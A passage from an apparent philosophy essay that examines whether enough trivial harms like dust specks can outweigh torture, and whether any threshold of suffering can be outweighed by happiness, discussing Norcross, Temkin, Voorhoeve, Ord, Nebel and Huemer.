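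The computer scientist Donald Knuth devised the arrows as a notation for very large numbers. One arrow means raising to a power, so 3^3 is 27. Two arrows mean a tower of powers, so 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. With three arrows, that result becomes the height of the tower, so 3^^^3 is a tower of more than seven trillion threes. A tower of only four threes has over 3.6 trillion digits, whereas the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 81 digits.

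One reader's comment, *How bad is the torture option?*, estimates how many specks would equal the torture. It assumes that we have ten perceptions a second and that a moment of torture is 524,288 times as bad as a speck. Fifty years contain about 16 billion tenths of a second (the comment gives 1.5 billion, which is roughly the number of seconds), so the torture equals about 8 × 10<sup>15</sup> specks. That is around a million for each person alive today, and far fewer than 3^^^3. People who prefer the specks can't defend their choice by adjusting the figures, because any finite exchange rate gives the same answer. They have to deny that specks add up in this way.

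### The transmitter room and the headaches

T. M. Scanlon raises the same problem in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He describes Jones, who has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. Equipment has crushed his hand and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, and the match has an hour left. Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones immediately, however many people are watching. On his theory, we compare individuals' objections one person at a time, and no viewer's objection is nearly as strong as Jones's.

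Alastair Norcross had reached the opposite kind of conclusion a year earlier in *Comparing Harms* (1997). He imagines a vast number of people with mild headaches that will last another hour unless someone kills an innocent person. He argues that for some finite number of headaches the killing is permissible. He addresses consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, so for them the question is whether the headaches or the death would be worse.

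Scanlon's question is about what we owe Jones, not which outcome is worse. Someone could rescue Jones because they owe it to him and still believe that a billion interrupted evenings are a greater loss overall. A threshold view is a claim about outcomes, so the case supports it only if our reaction to Jones is a judgement about which outcome is worse.

Norcross argues that enough headaches can outweigh a mildly sprained ankle. Nobody accepts the principle that anything worse than a headache is worse than any number of headaches, which would make one such sprain worse than billions of headaches. Enough sprains can in turn outweigh a broken ankle, and similar steps lead to some terrible mutilation that would outweigh a death if enough people suffered it. Someone who refuses the last step has to say that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe.

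### A chain from torture to specks

Norcross's sequence is a spectrum argument, which links a terrible harm to a trivial one through many small steps. We can build one for Yudkowsky's example. In the first case, one person is tortured for fifty years. In the second case, a thousand people suffer pain a tenth less intense for the same fifty years. Nearly everyone would say that this is worse. In the third case, the pain is less intense by another tenth, and a million people suffer it.

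After 125 such steps, the pain has fallen by a factor of 524,288, to the strength of a dust speck on the comment's scale. We can then cut its duration instead, by a tenth at each step, again multiplying the number of sufferers by a thousand.

| Step | Sufferers | Intensity (torture = 100) | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 50 years |
| 1 | 1,000 | 90 | 50 years |
| 2 | 10<sup>6</sup> | 81 | 50 years |
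| 3 | 10<sup>9</sup> | 73 | 50 years |
| 125 | 10<sup>375</sup> | 0.0002 (a speck) | 50 years |
| 126 | 10<sup>378</sup> | 0.0002 | 45 years |
| 348 | 10<sup>1044</sup> | 0.0002 | under a tenth of a second |

If each row is worse than the one before it, and "worse than" is transitive, then the last row is worse than the first. So 10<sup>1044</sup> people each getting a speck in the eye is worse than one person being tortured for fifty years, and 3^^^3 is a far larger number. The argument doesn't depend on the scale. If a drop of a tenth seems too big, the table can use smaller drops and more rows.

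A person can avoid the conclusion that enough dust specks outweigh torture by giving up transitivity or restricting which harms we may add together. They can also claim that one of the steps in the argument doesn't make things worse, even if it seems to, as believers in a threshold usually do. Or they can accept the conclusion.

### Accepting that the specks are worse

Yudkowsky thinks the torture is the lesser evil, and so do some philosophers who aren't utilitarians. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, lists Michael Huemer, Dustin Crummett and Philip Swenson among them, and argues that we should trust broad principles over judgments about single cases. If our intuitions are right nine times out of ten, a true principle that covers a hundred cases will look wrong in about ten of them, so we should expect apparent counterexamples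 to a principle like transitivity even if it is true.

That is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it doesn't clearly support the view that the specks outweigh the torture, because "no number of trivial harms is as bad as torture" is also a broad principle. Distrust of intuitions about huge numbers is a better reason to think the specks are worse. People whose offers hardly changed with the number of birds are unlikely to have reliable feelings about 3^^^3 specks.

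Norcross argues that we already accept such trades. Most people think a country may set its speed limit above 50 miles per hour, although a lower limit would almost certainly save lives and a higher one mainly saves time. He considers differences that might excuse us, such as that we can't identify the victims in advance and that we let them die rather than kill them. In reply to the second, he imagines Fred, who has the only cure for a town's headaches and will miss his train if he stops to save a drowning baby. Letting the baby die to cure the headaches seems as bad as killing someone to cure them. Marginal Revolution's *Headaches* (2006) discusses Norcross's example of one tortured death set against a second of headache for billions, and also says that we make such trades every day. Coal miners risk horrible deaths to heat our homes, and few of us think we must give up electricity.

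The most promising difference is that drivers and miners get something in return for the risk. Norcross uses this in *Great harms from small benefits grow* (1998). He argues that one death is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of death, which would kill five of them on average. Running that risk is better than each of them having a headache for a day, so one death is better than five million headaches. The second step is plausible largely because each person would be running a tiny risk to avoid their own headache. Someone already picked out to die gets nothing in return. Norcross's best answer comes from his earlier paper, where he points out that faster traffic also pollutes more, and the pollution kills people who may never go near a car. Those victims get nothing in return either, yet most of us don't think the speed limit is wrong.

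Another argument, from a comment in *Seq rerun torture vs dust specks*, relies only on impartiality. In a slightly simplified version, a trillion people already have different amounts of pain, from 0 units for the luckiest to 999,999,999,999 for the unluckiest, and torture adds a trillion units. If everyone gets one more unit, the amounts run from 1 to a trillion. If we torture the luckiest person instead, the amounts are the same but different people have them, so an impartial judge can't call either outcome worse.

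Believers in a threshold can accept all of this, because the extra unit pushes one person over the threshold, which is as bad as the torture. But among the 3^^^3 ordinary people in Yudkowsky's case, an immense number would be in agony just short of any sharp threshold, and a speck might take them past it. Believers in a sharp threshold can therefore prefer the specks only if everyone who gets one is otherwise fairly comfortable.

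If enough dust specks outweigh one person's torture, we would have to approve of fifty years of torture to spare people something they would forget in a minute. A participant in the discussion of *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture* objects that no one feels all the specks in a trillion different eyes, so nobody experiences a catastrophe. Another replies that the painless death of all life on Earth would be a catastrophe that nobody experienced.

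The objector then asks which world we would choose if we didn't know who in it we would be, and says he would never risk being the one torture victim among a trillion people. But ordinary life carries larger risks. The reply in the thread notes that the annual chance of dying on the road in rich countries is about 9 in 100,000. If only one such death in a thousand involves a minute of excruciating pain, the yearly risk of that is still some 86,000 times one in a trillion. The torture lasts fifty years rather than a minute, so the figures don't settle what we should choose, but they make it hard to believe that he would never take the risk.

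### Giving up transitivity

Larry Temkin, building on an example by Stuart Rachels, argued in 1996 that we should accept each step in the chain and reject transitivity. He considered a single, enormously long life and made three claims that all seem true. Any pain would be better than one that was slightly less intense and lasted twice as long. Pains form a range from torture down to a hangnail. Mild discomfort throughout a life of any length would be better than two years of excruciating torture. These claims form a circle because twenty-four doublings take us from two years of torture to over 32 million years of hangnail, with each stage worse than the last, yet the third claim implies that the hangnail is better than the torture.

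Temkin's explanation, developed in *Rethinking the Good* (2012), is that different considerations matter in different comparisons. When two pains are about equally severe, their duration and the number of people who have them determine which outcome is worse. When one is torture and the other a hangnail, severity determines it. If that is right, we have no reason to expect the verdicts to form a single ranking. This answer preserves more of what people believe about the individual comparisons than any other.

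Norcross doubts the comparison between torture and the hangnail because he suspects that we are picturing two years of torture in a normal lifetime. Two years out of 32 million is the same proportion as 2.6 minutes in a life of eighty years. Temkin suggested that it might take few steps to get from torture to the hangnail, since it takes only about twelve to get from red to violet through colours that look alike. Doubling the two years at each of twelve steps would give a life of 8,192 years. But the colours don't help us work out how much longer a slightly milder pain must last before it is worse, because orange isn't a lesser amount of red.

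Norcross also argues that enough drabness can be worse than torture. A very long and happy life could be worth living overall even if it included two years of torture, while a life of tasteless food, bad company, a lumpy bed and a constant hangnail might not be. The drab life would then be worse, though it contains nothing like torture. This argument works only against people who allow happiness to make up for torture within a life. Mogensen's threshold for whole lives allows that, but someone who applies the threshold to experiences will deny that the life with torture is worth living.

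Intransitive rankings can also leave us with no best option. Suppose we rank three harms in a circle, so that one death is preferable to a million broken legs, the broken legs are preferable to ten billion headaches, and the headaches are preferable to the death. Norcross imagines the driver of a runaway trolley facing these harms. If the driver does nothing, all three occur, and each of three buttons would limit the damage to a different one. Whichever button he presses, another would have been better.

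Bentham's Bulldog adds that intransitivity conflicts with the way we judge combinations. Suppose one pair of harms is the death and the broken legs, in separate galaxies, and another is the broken legs and the headaches, also in separate galaxies. The first pair seems less bad if we compare the death with the legs and the legs with the headaches, since the death is less bad than the legs and the legs are less bad than the headaches. But the second pair seems less bad if we compare the legs with the legs and the headaches with the death, since the legs are equally bad and the headaches are less bad than the death. Temkin can reply that we can't judge a whole by its parts in this way, but he would then have to give up another principle that seemed safe.

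The philosopher Theron Pummer has raised a deeper problem, which Bentham's Bulldog summarises. It arises when we compare each row of the table with the original torture rather than with the row before it. A thousand people with pain at 90 are worse than one person at 100, while the specks, according to Temkin, are not. So somewhere in the table, a row that is worse than the original torture is followed by one that is not, although the pain is only a tenth lower and a thousand times as many people have it. This follows whether or not "worse than" is transitive, so people who give up transitivity to avoid a sudden jump in the badness of pain still face one.

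### Counting only harms of comparable size

A third response, which philosophers call limited aggregation, restricts which harms we can add together. Frances Kamm holds that when one person's life is at stake, someone else's sore throat shouldn't decide whom we help. Alex Voorhoeve's *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014) turned this idea into the rule that we add up only those claims for help that are strong enough to be relevant beside the strongest claim they compete with. Large numbers of people who would lose a leg might outweigh one who would die, but no number of people with headaches could.

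Voorhoeve's reason for drawing the line is attractive. Each of us may care more about ourselves than about strangers, but only up to a point. I may refuse to give up both my legs to save a stranger's life, but I should put up with a headache to save it. If I couldn't justify putting my own claim before the stranger's, a third party shouldn't count it against the stranger either. A commenter in *Revisiting torture vs dust specks* uses the same idea to defend choosing the specks, arguing that anyone who could save another person from fifty years of torture by taking a speck in the eye ought to do it. The commenter has little sympathy for those who wouldn't, but admits having no good way to draw the line as the speck gets worse.

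The rule fits our reactions to Jones and to the headaches better than any rival, but it has an odd result: adding an option that someone won't choose can change which of the other options is right. If Norcross's driver has only two buttons, one leading to a million broken legs and the other to ten billion headaches, he should choose the broken legs, because the harms are close enough in severity to add up. If he also has the third button, which would kill one person, the headaches no longer count, because they are too minor next to a life. He should then press the button that leads only to headaches. Voorhoeve accepts such shifts because he thinks that whose claims matter depends on whom they compete with.

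Patrick Tomlin, in *On Limited Aggregation* (2017), showed that adding the same harm to both groups can also change which one we should save. Suppose we can save either one person from a broken leg or a hundred thousand people from headaches, and there are enough headaches to outweigh the broken leg. Now suppose each group also includes one person who will die without our help. The two lives balance, but on a natural version of the rule they also make the headaches irrelevant, so we should now save the group with the broken leg. A rule for ranking outcomes that worked like this would break separability, which requires that such additions make no difference.

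Repeated choices make the rule even harder to defend. Suppose a million people are each about to suffer an hour of agony, and we can prevent any one person's agony by giving all million a mild headache for a minute. If we consider each choice separately, the rule tells us to do this every time. Each person then escapes an hour of agony but has a million minutes of headache, which is nearly two years. Many of them would rather have had the hour of agony. A defender can reply that we should judge the whole series together, but then what we owe the next sufferer depends on how many others are waiting.

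Some people side with the torture victim for the simpler reason that he would be the worst off. Pummer (2013) argues in *The Ethics of Distribution* that this view has an unwelcome implication. In one case, Jane is so miserable that her life isn't worth living, and someone else is just as miserable at each moment but lives far longer, and is therefore far worse off. If the worst off always come first, we should spare the longer-lived sufferer a mild headache rather than spare Jane many years of misery.

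Limited aggregation is mainly a theory about whom to help, and it doesn't obviously apply to successors. The trillion flourishing beings in One Victim have no claim to exist that could be weighed against the victim's suffering. If we treat limited aggregation as a theory of which outcomes are worse, it produces the circular ranking that Temkin accepted, because the harms in neighbouring rows of the table are comparable but those in the first and last rows are not.

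### From specks to happiness

Yudkowsky's puzzle compares two harms, and the same people exist whichever one occurs. Judging a flourishing successor civilisation means weighing harm against happiness, and its members wouldn't exist otherwise. So a person can think that enough specks are worse than torture and still deny that any amount of happiness makes up for torture. Absolute negative utilitarians, for example, count only suffering, but they can still add up specks.

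Believers in a lexical threshold find it harder to say that enough specks are worse than torture, because they think happiness can make up for small harms. Suppose one happy day in somebody's life makes up for one dust speck in somebody else's eye. By separability we can repeat the exchange as often as we like, so 10<sup>1044</sup> happy days make up for 10<sup>1044</sup> specks. If those specks are worse than fifty years of torture, the same happy days must also make up for the torture, which a lexical threshold rules out. To avoid this while keeping transitivity and separability, a person who thinks the specks are worse has to say that no amount of happiness could make up for even one speck.

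They could instead give up separability, for instance by holding that additional happiness matters less and less as the total grows, and that its value never passes some ceiling. Happiness could then make up for a few specks but not for 10<sup>1044</sup> of them, or for the torture. But whether a new happy life makes up for a toothache would depend on how much happiness there is in distant galaxies or was in ancient Egypt.

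Denying that specks can outweigh torture also doesn't commit anyone to denying that happiness can. Lexical total utilitarians think no number of specks is as bad as torture, because specks never affect the score that takes priority, but they think enough excellent lives could make up for torture. Someone who thinks neither specks nor happiness can outweigh torture, and who also wants to keep transitivity and separability, has to find a row in the table that is not worse than the one before it.

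## Is any threshold bound to be arbitrary?

Anyone who denies that enough dust specks outweigh torture has to say which step in the chain fails, though the cases on either side of that step look almost the same. The same difficulty arises in drawing a line between suffering that happiness can make up for and suffering that it can't. One patient's agony could fall just short of the line and another's just beyond it, and even someone who had felt both might be unable to tell which was worse.

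Calling such a line arbitrary can mean two things. It can mean that we don't know where the line is, which is only a mild reason to doubt that there is one. It can also mean that nothing about the suffering on one side could explain why it matters so differently from the suffering on the other. A legislature can set the age of majority at eighteen without believing that people change on their eighteenth birthday, because the law needs a line and any nearby age would do. Someone who believes in a threshold for suffering can't defend the line this way, because she thinks it marks a real difference in how bad things are.

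### Three places for a break

Ord uses a similar chain from extreme agony down to a pinprick. Suppose that a million people suffering at any level is only finitely many times as bad as a million people suffering one level down. Then a million people in agony is only finitely many times as bad as a million pinpricks, because multiplying finitely many finite numbers gives a finite number. With 125 levels and a factor of ten at each, the figure would be 10<sup>125</sup>. A million pinpricks are in turn finitely many times as bad as one, and a happy year can make up for one pinprick. So if we keep adding small amounts of happiness, we eventually have enough to make up for the agony.

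To resist this, a believer in a threshold has to put a break somewhere. Ord finds three places it could go. It could fall between two almost identical intensities of pain, between some number of pinpricks and that number plus one, or in the value of happiness, if there is some small improvement that no amount of extra happiness could provide. All three seem very unintuitive to him, though he can imagine someone accepting one of them if they had to.

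Knutsson (2016) objects to Ord's phrase "infinitely worse" because someone who believes in a threshold need only say that some suffering is worse than any number of certain other things. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* adds that the phrase "finitely many times as bad" assumes that real numbers measure badness and that we can add them up. Those assumptions rule out a threshold from the start, so Ord would have to argue for them.

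Both points are fair, and the (*S*, *H*) system, which counts tortured lives first, shows that a threshold view does not need infinite numbers. But the argument that moves in small steps from torture to specks does not need them either. If no number of specks is as bad as the torture, then, given transitivity and completeness, there must be a step where some number of people suffering one pain is worse than any number suffering the next, only slightly milder one. So the reply about infinity answers Ord's wording but does not remove this break between similar pains.

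### Slightly worse suffering, vastly more happiness

Another version of the objection brings in happiness directly. Let *S* be the worst suffering that happiness can make up for, and let *S*\* be the mildest suffering that it can't. Let *G* be a population happy enough for *S* and *G* together to be better than Empty, the future with nobody in it. Now compare that future with one containing *S*\* and a population *n* times as good as *G*. Since nothing makes up for *S*\*, the second future is worse than Empty, and so

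*S* + *G* ≻ Empty ≻ *S*\* + *nG*.

This holds for every *n*. If *G* is the trillion flourishing lives of Clean and *n* is 10<sup>16</sup>, the second future has as many flourishing lives as Vast. Someone who believes in a threshold must still prefer the first future, because it spares one being a barely noticeable increase in pain.

The extra value could come from people already in *G*, which matters to those who doubt that creating happy people does any good. Some who would otherwise die young could live decades longer, or some whose suffering is intense but below the line could be relieved of it. In the second case, the believer would leave any number of people in severe pain to keep one person's pain from becoming very slightly worse.

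Some defenders reply that *S* and *S*\* don't exist. Just as there is no largest number below 5, there may be no worst suffering that happiness can make up for. Suppose we score suffering with the hyperreal numbers, which add infinitely large and infinitely small quantities to the ordinary ones, and give mild harms finite scores and agonies infinite ones. Adding one to a finite score leaves it finite, and halving an infinite score leaves it infinite, so the scale has no last level that happiness can make up for and no first level that it can't.

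This defeats the objection as stated, but a small change repairs it. Two amounts can differ only slightly even if there are infinitely many amounts between them, as with 1,000,000 and 1,000,001. Suppose a flame causes the suffering, and a hotter flame always causes a worse burn. If cool flames cause finitely bad burns and very hot ones cause infinitely bad burns, some temperature must separate the two. We can then choose two flames a hundredth of a degree apart, one on each side of that temperature, and make the comparison with those.

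A defender can still say that temperature is the wrong scale, since a tiny change in a cause sometimes has a large effect. Most people can sit in water at 35°C for a long time, but a few degrees above 40°C the heat quickly becomes intolerable, because nerves that signal painful heat have begun to fire. The pain seems to jump when plotted against temperature, but much of the jump may disappear when it is plotted against how many nerves are firing and how often. The example shows how a sudden change in feeling could arise, but it gives no reason to expect one exactly at the proposed threshold.

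### An hour less of torture

The idealised chooser's two packages raise a related difficulty. The first combined seventy years of torture with two trillion happy lives. The second had one hour less of torture, but its two trillion lives fell just short of the line. If each of the roughly 614,000 hours of torture counts separately, she must take the second package.

This case depends on how little of the worse pain the second package removes, whereas the flame comparison depends on a tiny difference between two pains. A wide gap between torture and the suffering in the two trillion lives would make the case a little less shocking, but preventing an hour of torture would still take priority over preventing all of that suffering.

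Someone who counts tortured lives instead of hours avoids this problem. Both packages contain one tortured life, so she compares the happiness of the other lives and takes the first package. But on this way of counting, the torture could last for seven hundred years instead of seventy without making the outcome any worse. The problem also returns in borderline cases. If a life counts as tortured only because of its final hour, removing that hour takes priority over everything in the other two trillion lives.

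Another reply is to trust the idealised chooser over any formula, so that if she would take the first package, it is better. But her choices have to be consistent. Suppose she would accept an extra hour of torture to avoid the two trillion lives of near-agony, and suppose enough bliss could make up for those lives. Then enough bliss, added to the happy lives she gets instead, could make up for the hour. If every hour is equally bad and can be judged separately, repeating the exchange 614,000 times shows that enough bliss could make up for all seventy years. So if she takes the first package, she has to either deny that bliss can make up for near-agony or give up the threshold.

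### High lines and low lines

The problem of cases just above and just below the threshold would arise wherever it was set. A defender also has to choose where to set it, and a high threshold and a low one have different drawbacks.

If the threshold is so high that only the worst torture imaginable lies beyond it, enough happiness can make up for any amount of suffering just below it. A future with ten trillion beings in such suffering would be better than Empty if it also had enough flourishing lives, which is what total utilitarians say about Vast. The suffering of the child in Omelas would probably fall below the threshold too, so the view would no longer support the judgement that draws many people to it. A high threshold therefore gives up most of the protection that a threshold seemed to offer. Yet it still requires the most disturbing trade between kinds of suffering, which is accepting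 any amount of near-agony to prevent a small amount of the worst torture.

If the threshold is instead low enough for a broken hip to cross it, Clean would be worse than Empty if its people had bodies like ours, as it was with cluster headaches. The view would then hardly differ in practice from the lexical view, which gives preventing even a thorn prick priority over happiness. If the suffering of a dying shrimp also crosses the threshold, no world with a sea like ours could be better than an empty one.

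The low end does have more natural places for a line. Citing the philosopher Justin Klocksiem, the Center for Reducing Suffering suggests that pleasure can always make up for mild discomfort, while genuine pain is worse than any amount of discomfort or lost pleasure. We at least recognise the difference between discomfort and pain for other reasons. But a bad toothache is genuine pain, so on this view it would be worse than any amount of lost pleasure. Zero lifetime well-being, below which a life is not worth living, is also a natural place for a line, but a threshold there would let one barely bad life make any flourishing civilisation worse than nothing.

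Drawing the line where the sufferer can no longer consent seems the best way to justify a threshold somewhere in between, because a slight increase in pain can then come with a real change in how the person regards it. But people lose the ability to consent at different intensities, and an animal or a simple machine may never have had it. Cluster headaches would also still cross this line, at least for some patients. Whether a successor civilisation fell below Empty would then depend largely on whether its designers had removed such conditions from its members' minds and bodies.

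### A curve instead of a cliff

In the (*S*, *H*) system, happiness offsets suffering unit for unit below the line and not at all above it. Ord calls equal weights below a threshold "a particularly odd kind of discontinuity". Some defenders avoid it by making the happiness needed to offset suffering rise without limit as the suffering approaches the line. They relate the suffering to something measurable, such as the activity of pain nerves, and ask how much happiness an ideally informed person would need to be indifferent between having both the suffering and the happiness and having neither.

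Suppose, for example, that the threshold is 100 on a scale of severity, and that it takes *s*/(100 − *s*) happy lives to make up for suffering of severity *s*.

| Severity of suffering | Happy lives needed |
| --- | --- |
| 50 | 1 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 99 | 99 |
| 99.99 | 9,999 |
| 99.9999 | 999,999 |
| 100 or more | No number is enough |

The formula is only an illustration. A curve of this kind could stay nearly flat until just before the line or start climbing much earlier, but on any version the number of happy lives needed grows without limit as suffering approaches the line. A believer in the curve can therefore say that the radical part of her view comes well before the line, where making up for one person's suffering might already take a number of happy lives too large to write down. The final step to "no number is enough" seems small by comparison. It also matters less in practice, because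 any real civilisation can contain only a limited amount of happiness and so could not make up for suffering even somewhat short of the line.

The curve removes one odd feature of a threshold, that a little happiness could make up for suffering just short of the line. But it doesn't answer the comparison between *S* and *S*\*. Suffering of 99.9999 with two million happy lives is still better than Empty, while suffering of 100 is still worse, however many happy lives are added. The curve also creates large new differences between similar levels of suffering. From 99.99 to 99.9999, suffering increases by about a hundredth of a point, but the happiness needed to make up for it increases a hundredfold.

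Enormous finite numbers cause similar trouble even without a threshold. Suppose that each level of suffering is ten times as bad as the one below. If it took 10<sup>50</sup> happy lives to make up for a cluster headache, there would be about fifty levels between that headache and a harm that one happy life could make up for. If it took a number with ten billion zeros, there would be about ten billion levels. We should then be willing to give everyone on Earth a headache at level 10,000,000,000 to spare one person a headache at level 10,000,000,010. Going from a number of lives that a universe could contain to a number that nobody could write down is therefore already a large step, and someone who won't take it has no reason to go further and say that no finite number would be enough.

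The main weakness is that the argument doesn't establish the shape of the curve. Many total utilitarians agree that for any amount of happiness, some possible suffering would take more to make up for. But a quantity can grow without limit and still be finite at every point, as *s*<sup>2</sup> is. On such a curve, a finite amount of happiness can make up for any given suffering. The threshold comes from choosing a curve that goes to infinity at 100, so the curve describes a threshold without giving us a reason to believe in one.

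We could look for evidence by working out how much bliss the idealised chooser would demand in return for being boiled alive for an hour, half an hour, a minute or a second, or for having only her arm or hand in the water. If her demands rose towards infinity at some point, that would support the curve. But scope insensitivity makes our guesses about her answers less reliable as the numbers grow.

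A defender of the curve can also argue that small physical changes near the line cause large changes in how the suffering feels. Then *S* and *S*\* would be close only on the scale of the flame, and the person suffering them would find them utterly different. This is possible, but someone has to show that it is true. The defender who proposed the curve came to see this as the crucial point when critics pressed him with these comparisons. He accepted that if small changes near the line make only small differences to how the suffering feels, his central claim is more or less refuted. He wasn't sure whether the differences are small, but he moved some way towards thinking the claim was wrong.

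### Lines without sharp edges

Knutsson compares extreme suffering with baldness. Some people are bald and others aren't, but we don't have to believe that losing a single hair ever made anyone bald. Similarly, there may be different orders of suffering with no sharp boundary between them. The Center for Reducing Suffering also denies that lexical views need an abrupt threshold.

How much the appeal to vagueness helps depends on what vagueness is. Some philosophers think that vague words have sharp boundaries that we can't discover. If so, one hair does make the difference between being bald and not, and the objection about neighbouring pains still stands. Others think that a vague word allows several acceptable ways of making it precise. On this view, each way of making "extreme suffering" precise puts a break somewhere, so it is true that there is a break, but it doesn't definitely fall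 between any particular pair of pains.

A third approach lets statements be partly true. The chain from torture to specks had 348 steps, and a defender could say that "this step makes things worse" is 99.7 per cent true of each one. In one standard system of many-valued logic, the shortfalls add up when we combine the steps, and 348 shortfalls of 0.3 per cent total more than 100 per cent. If we let transitivity carry these shortfalls over to the conclusion, the claim that the specks are worse than the torture could be completely false even though every step leading to it is almost completely true. This explains why each step is so persuasive and why many of us still reject the conclusion.

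Little depends on whether a borderline case counts as bald, but a person who has to choose between *S* + *G* and *S*\* + *nG* needs a verdict, and a vague threshold doesn't provide a definite one in the grey area. That may be acceptable. If the two pains are close together, the view no longer requires us to give up an unlimited amount of happiness to avoid the worse one. If they are far enough apart to be on clearly different sides, the worse pain is noticeably worse, and the objection is much weaker. Vagueness is therefore a good answer to the comparison of neighbouring pains, but it does little to answer the case of the extra hour, where the torture is clearly beyond the line and a defender could make the other suffering clearly short of it.

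We can also remove the break by putting a ceiling on the value of happiness, of the kind discussed with the specks. In Knutsson's example, the ceiling is a million units, so happiness can make up for 500,000 units of suffering but not two million. Suppose *S* contains 999,000 units of suffering and *S*\* contains 1,001,000. If *G* is worth 999,500 units of happiness, *S* + *G* is worth +500, while *S*\* + *nG* is worth −1,000 at best. The first future is still better, but only slightly, as we would expect when the sufferings are so similar. The threshold falls where suffering passes the ceiling, which needn't be a special point on the scale of pain.

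This puts the break in the value of happiness, the third of Ord's places, and it removes the sudden jump better than the curve does. But it gives up separability, and enough toothaches can pass the ceiling, as enough specks could. If a toothache subtracts a hundredth of a unit, a trillion of them subtract ten billion units, and Clean would be worse than Empty if everyone in it had a toothache. To avoid that, the defender would have to put a ceiling on the badness of toothaches too.

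Ceilings of that sort can even give some sufferings priority over others without a sharp break. Suppose the badness of *n* people suffering at severity *s* is *s* × *n*/(*n* + 1), which rises with *n* but never reaches *s*. A thousand people at severity 100 score 99.9, which is worse than any number of people at severity 99. But one person at 100 scores 50, which is less bad than two people at 99, who score 66. As severity decreases in small steps, the ceiling drops only slightly each time, but it eventually falls from the level of torture to almost nothing. But this formula also makes ten trillion victims hardly worse than a thousand, and few people who care enough about agony to want a threshold could accept that.

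### A minimum margin

Nebel's minimum margin keeps separability and lets each person's suffering count in full. Write *i* and *t* for a future's totals on the important and trivial dimensions. With a margin Δ, future *X* is at least as good as future *Y* if and only if

*i*<sub>*X*</sub> − *i*<sub>*Y*</sub> > Δ, or both *i*<sub>*X*</sub> ≥ *i*<sub>*Y*</sub> and *t*<sub>*X*</sub> ≥ *t*<sub>*Y*</sub>.

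If the margin Δ is zero, this is the ordinary lexical ranking. If Δ is larger, some pairs of futures can't be ranked, because one is better in trivial ways and the other is better in important ways by less than Δ.

Nebel illustrates the difference with a prisoner who faces many years of torture. We can either spare her a few hours of agony or relieve some number of people's minor headaches. On the ordinary lexical ranking, it would be wrong to relieve the headaches, however many there were. Nebel thinks that with enough headaches, neither choice would be wrong. But if we could spare her a full year of torture, he thinks it would be wrong to relieve the headaches instead.

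The margin helps with the extra hour of torture. If we score suffering beyond the line on the important dimension and everything else on the trivial one, an hour falls well within any margin that is close to a year. Neither package is then better, so the chooser may take the one with the happy lives. The margin also helps with *S* and *S*\*, since a being slightly past the line adds very little to the important total. In both cases, the view no longer requires the choice that seemed absurd, but it still permits it. The chooser would do nothing wrong by accepting two trillion lives of near-agony to spare herself one more hour of torture, and many people would say that she must refuse.

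Nebel also points out that a gain on the important dimension can't outweigh even the smallest loss on the trivial dimension if the gain is smaller than the margin. If a few hours of agony fell below the margin, sparing the prisoner those hours would be no better than sparing one person a mild headache. He says this has no appeal, and he treats a single margin only as a starting point.

A margin also has a sharp cutoff. Sparing the prisoner slightly less torture than Δ can't be ranked against relieving a billion headaches, but sparing her slightly more than Δ is better than relieving them. This is a less drastic change than the earlier one, because the verdict goes from "neither is better" to "better" instead of from "better than nothing" to "worse than nothing". But a defender of the margin still has to explain why it is a year of torture and not eleven months.

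The gentler break also allows a series of permissible choices to add up to a wrong one. Suppose a guard can spare the prisoner one hour of torture at a time, but each time he relieves a vast number of headaches instead. Since an hour is within the margin, none of these choices is wrong. After 8,766 of them, he has left her to be tortured for a full year in order to relieve headaches, which Nebel thinks would have been wrong as a single choice.

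## What does a threshold imply when extreme suffering is only a small risk?

The comparisons so far assumed that we know what each future contains. Anyone founding a real civilisation would know much less. Even if they aimed at Clean, there would still be some chance that an accident, a cruel ruler or a flaw in the design of a new kind of mind would leave someone in agony for life.

Someone who averages the pairs (*S*, *H*) prefers Empty to Clean if Clean carries even a one in a trillion chance of a victim. On this view, the founders should give up, however happy the civilisation would almost certainly be. Hardly any two options carry exactly the same chance of a tortured life, so happiness would almost never decide other choices either.

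### Huemer's three answers

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that extending a lexical priority to uncertain choices always leads to absurd results. He compares an action that brings a large quantity of a lesser good, but has probability *p* of violating a higher-priority consideration, with an action that does neither. In our case, the choice is between founding a happy civilisation that has probability *p* of containing a tortured life and founding nothing. If *p* is 1, someone who accepts the threshold founds nothing. Huemer finds three possible answers to what she should do when *p* is smaller.

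A threshold would be absurdly demanding if any chance of extreme suffering above zero settled the matter, because almost every possible outcome has some chance of happening. Similarly, a person who must never risk breaking a promise could never act, since any act might break a promise she has forgotten making.

She could instead say that the priority applies only when the suffering is certain. The threshold would then never matter in practice, because we are never certain what an action will lead to. A civilisation with a 99.99 per cent chance of ten trillion victims could be worth founding if it were happy enough.

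Or she could choose a cutoff between zero and one. Suppose it is 1 per cent, and founders are considering two projects in different galaxies. Each would produce enormous happiness and has a 0.9 per cent chance of producing a tortured life. Each is permissible whether or not the founders carry out the other. But the chance that at least one of them produces a tortured life is nearly 1.8 per cent, so carrying out both is forbidden. This violates a principle Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". He includes the words "whether or not" to exclude cases like that of a bomb disposal officer who can safely cut either the red wire or the blue one but will set off the bomb if she cuts both. Cutting the red wire is right only if she leaves the blue one alone. The two projects don't interfere in this way.

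Believers in a threshold can't avoid the problem of risk by appealing to intentions, because their claim is about how much agony an outcome contains. People who object to Omelas because the citizens use the child might avoid it, because their rule forbids only intended harm, and perhaps we can be certain of our own intentions even when we can't foresee the results. Huemer doubts that we can be, and he points out that we would still have to decide how sure we must be that the person we mean to harm is innocent.

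Huemer concludes that we should give up lexical priority. If a reason has finite weight *W*, a probability *p* that it applies has weight *p* × *W*. If a tortured life has a value of −10<sup>15</sup> and a flourishing life has a value of +100, then a one in a trillion chance of a tortured life counts for −1,000, which ten flourishing lives would balance.

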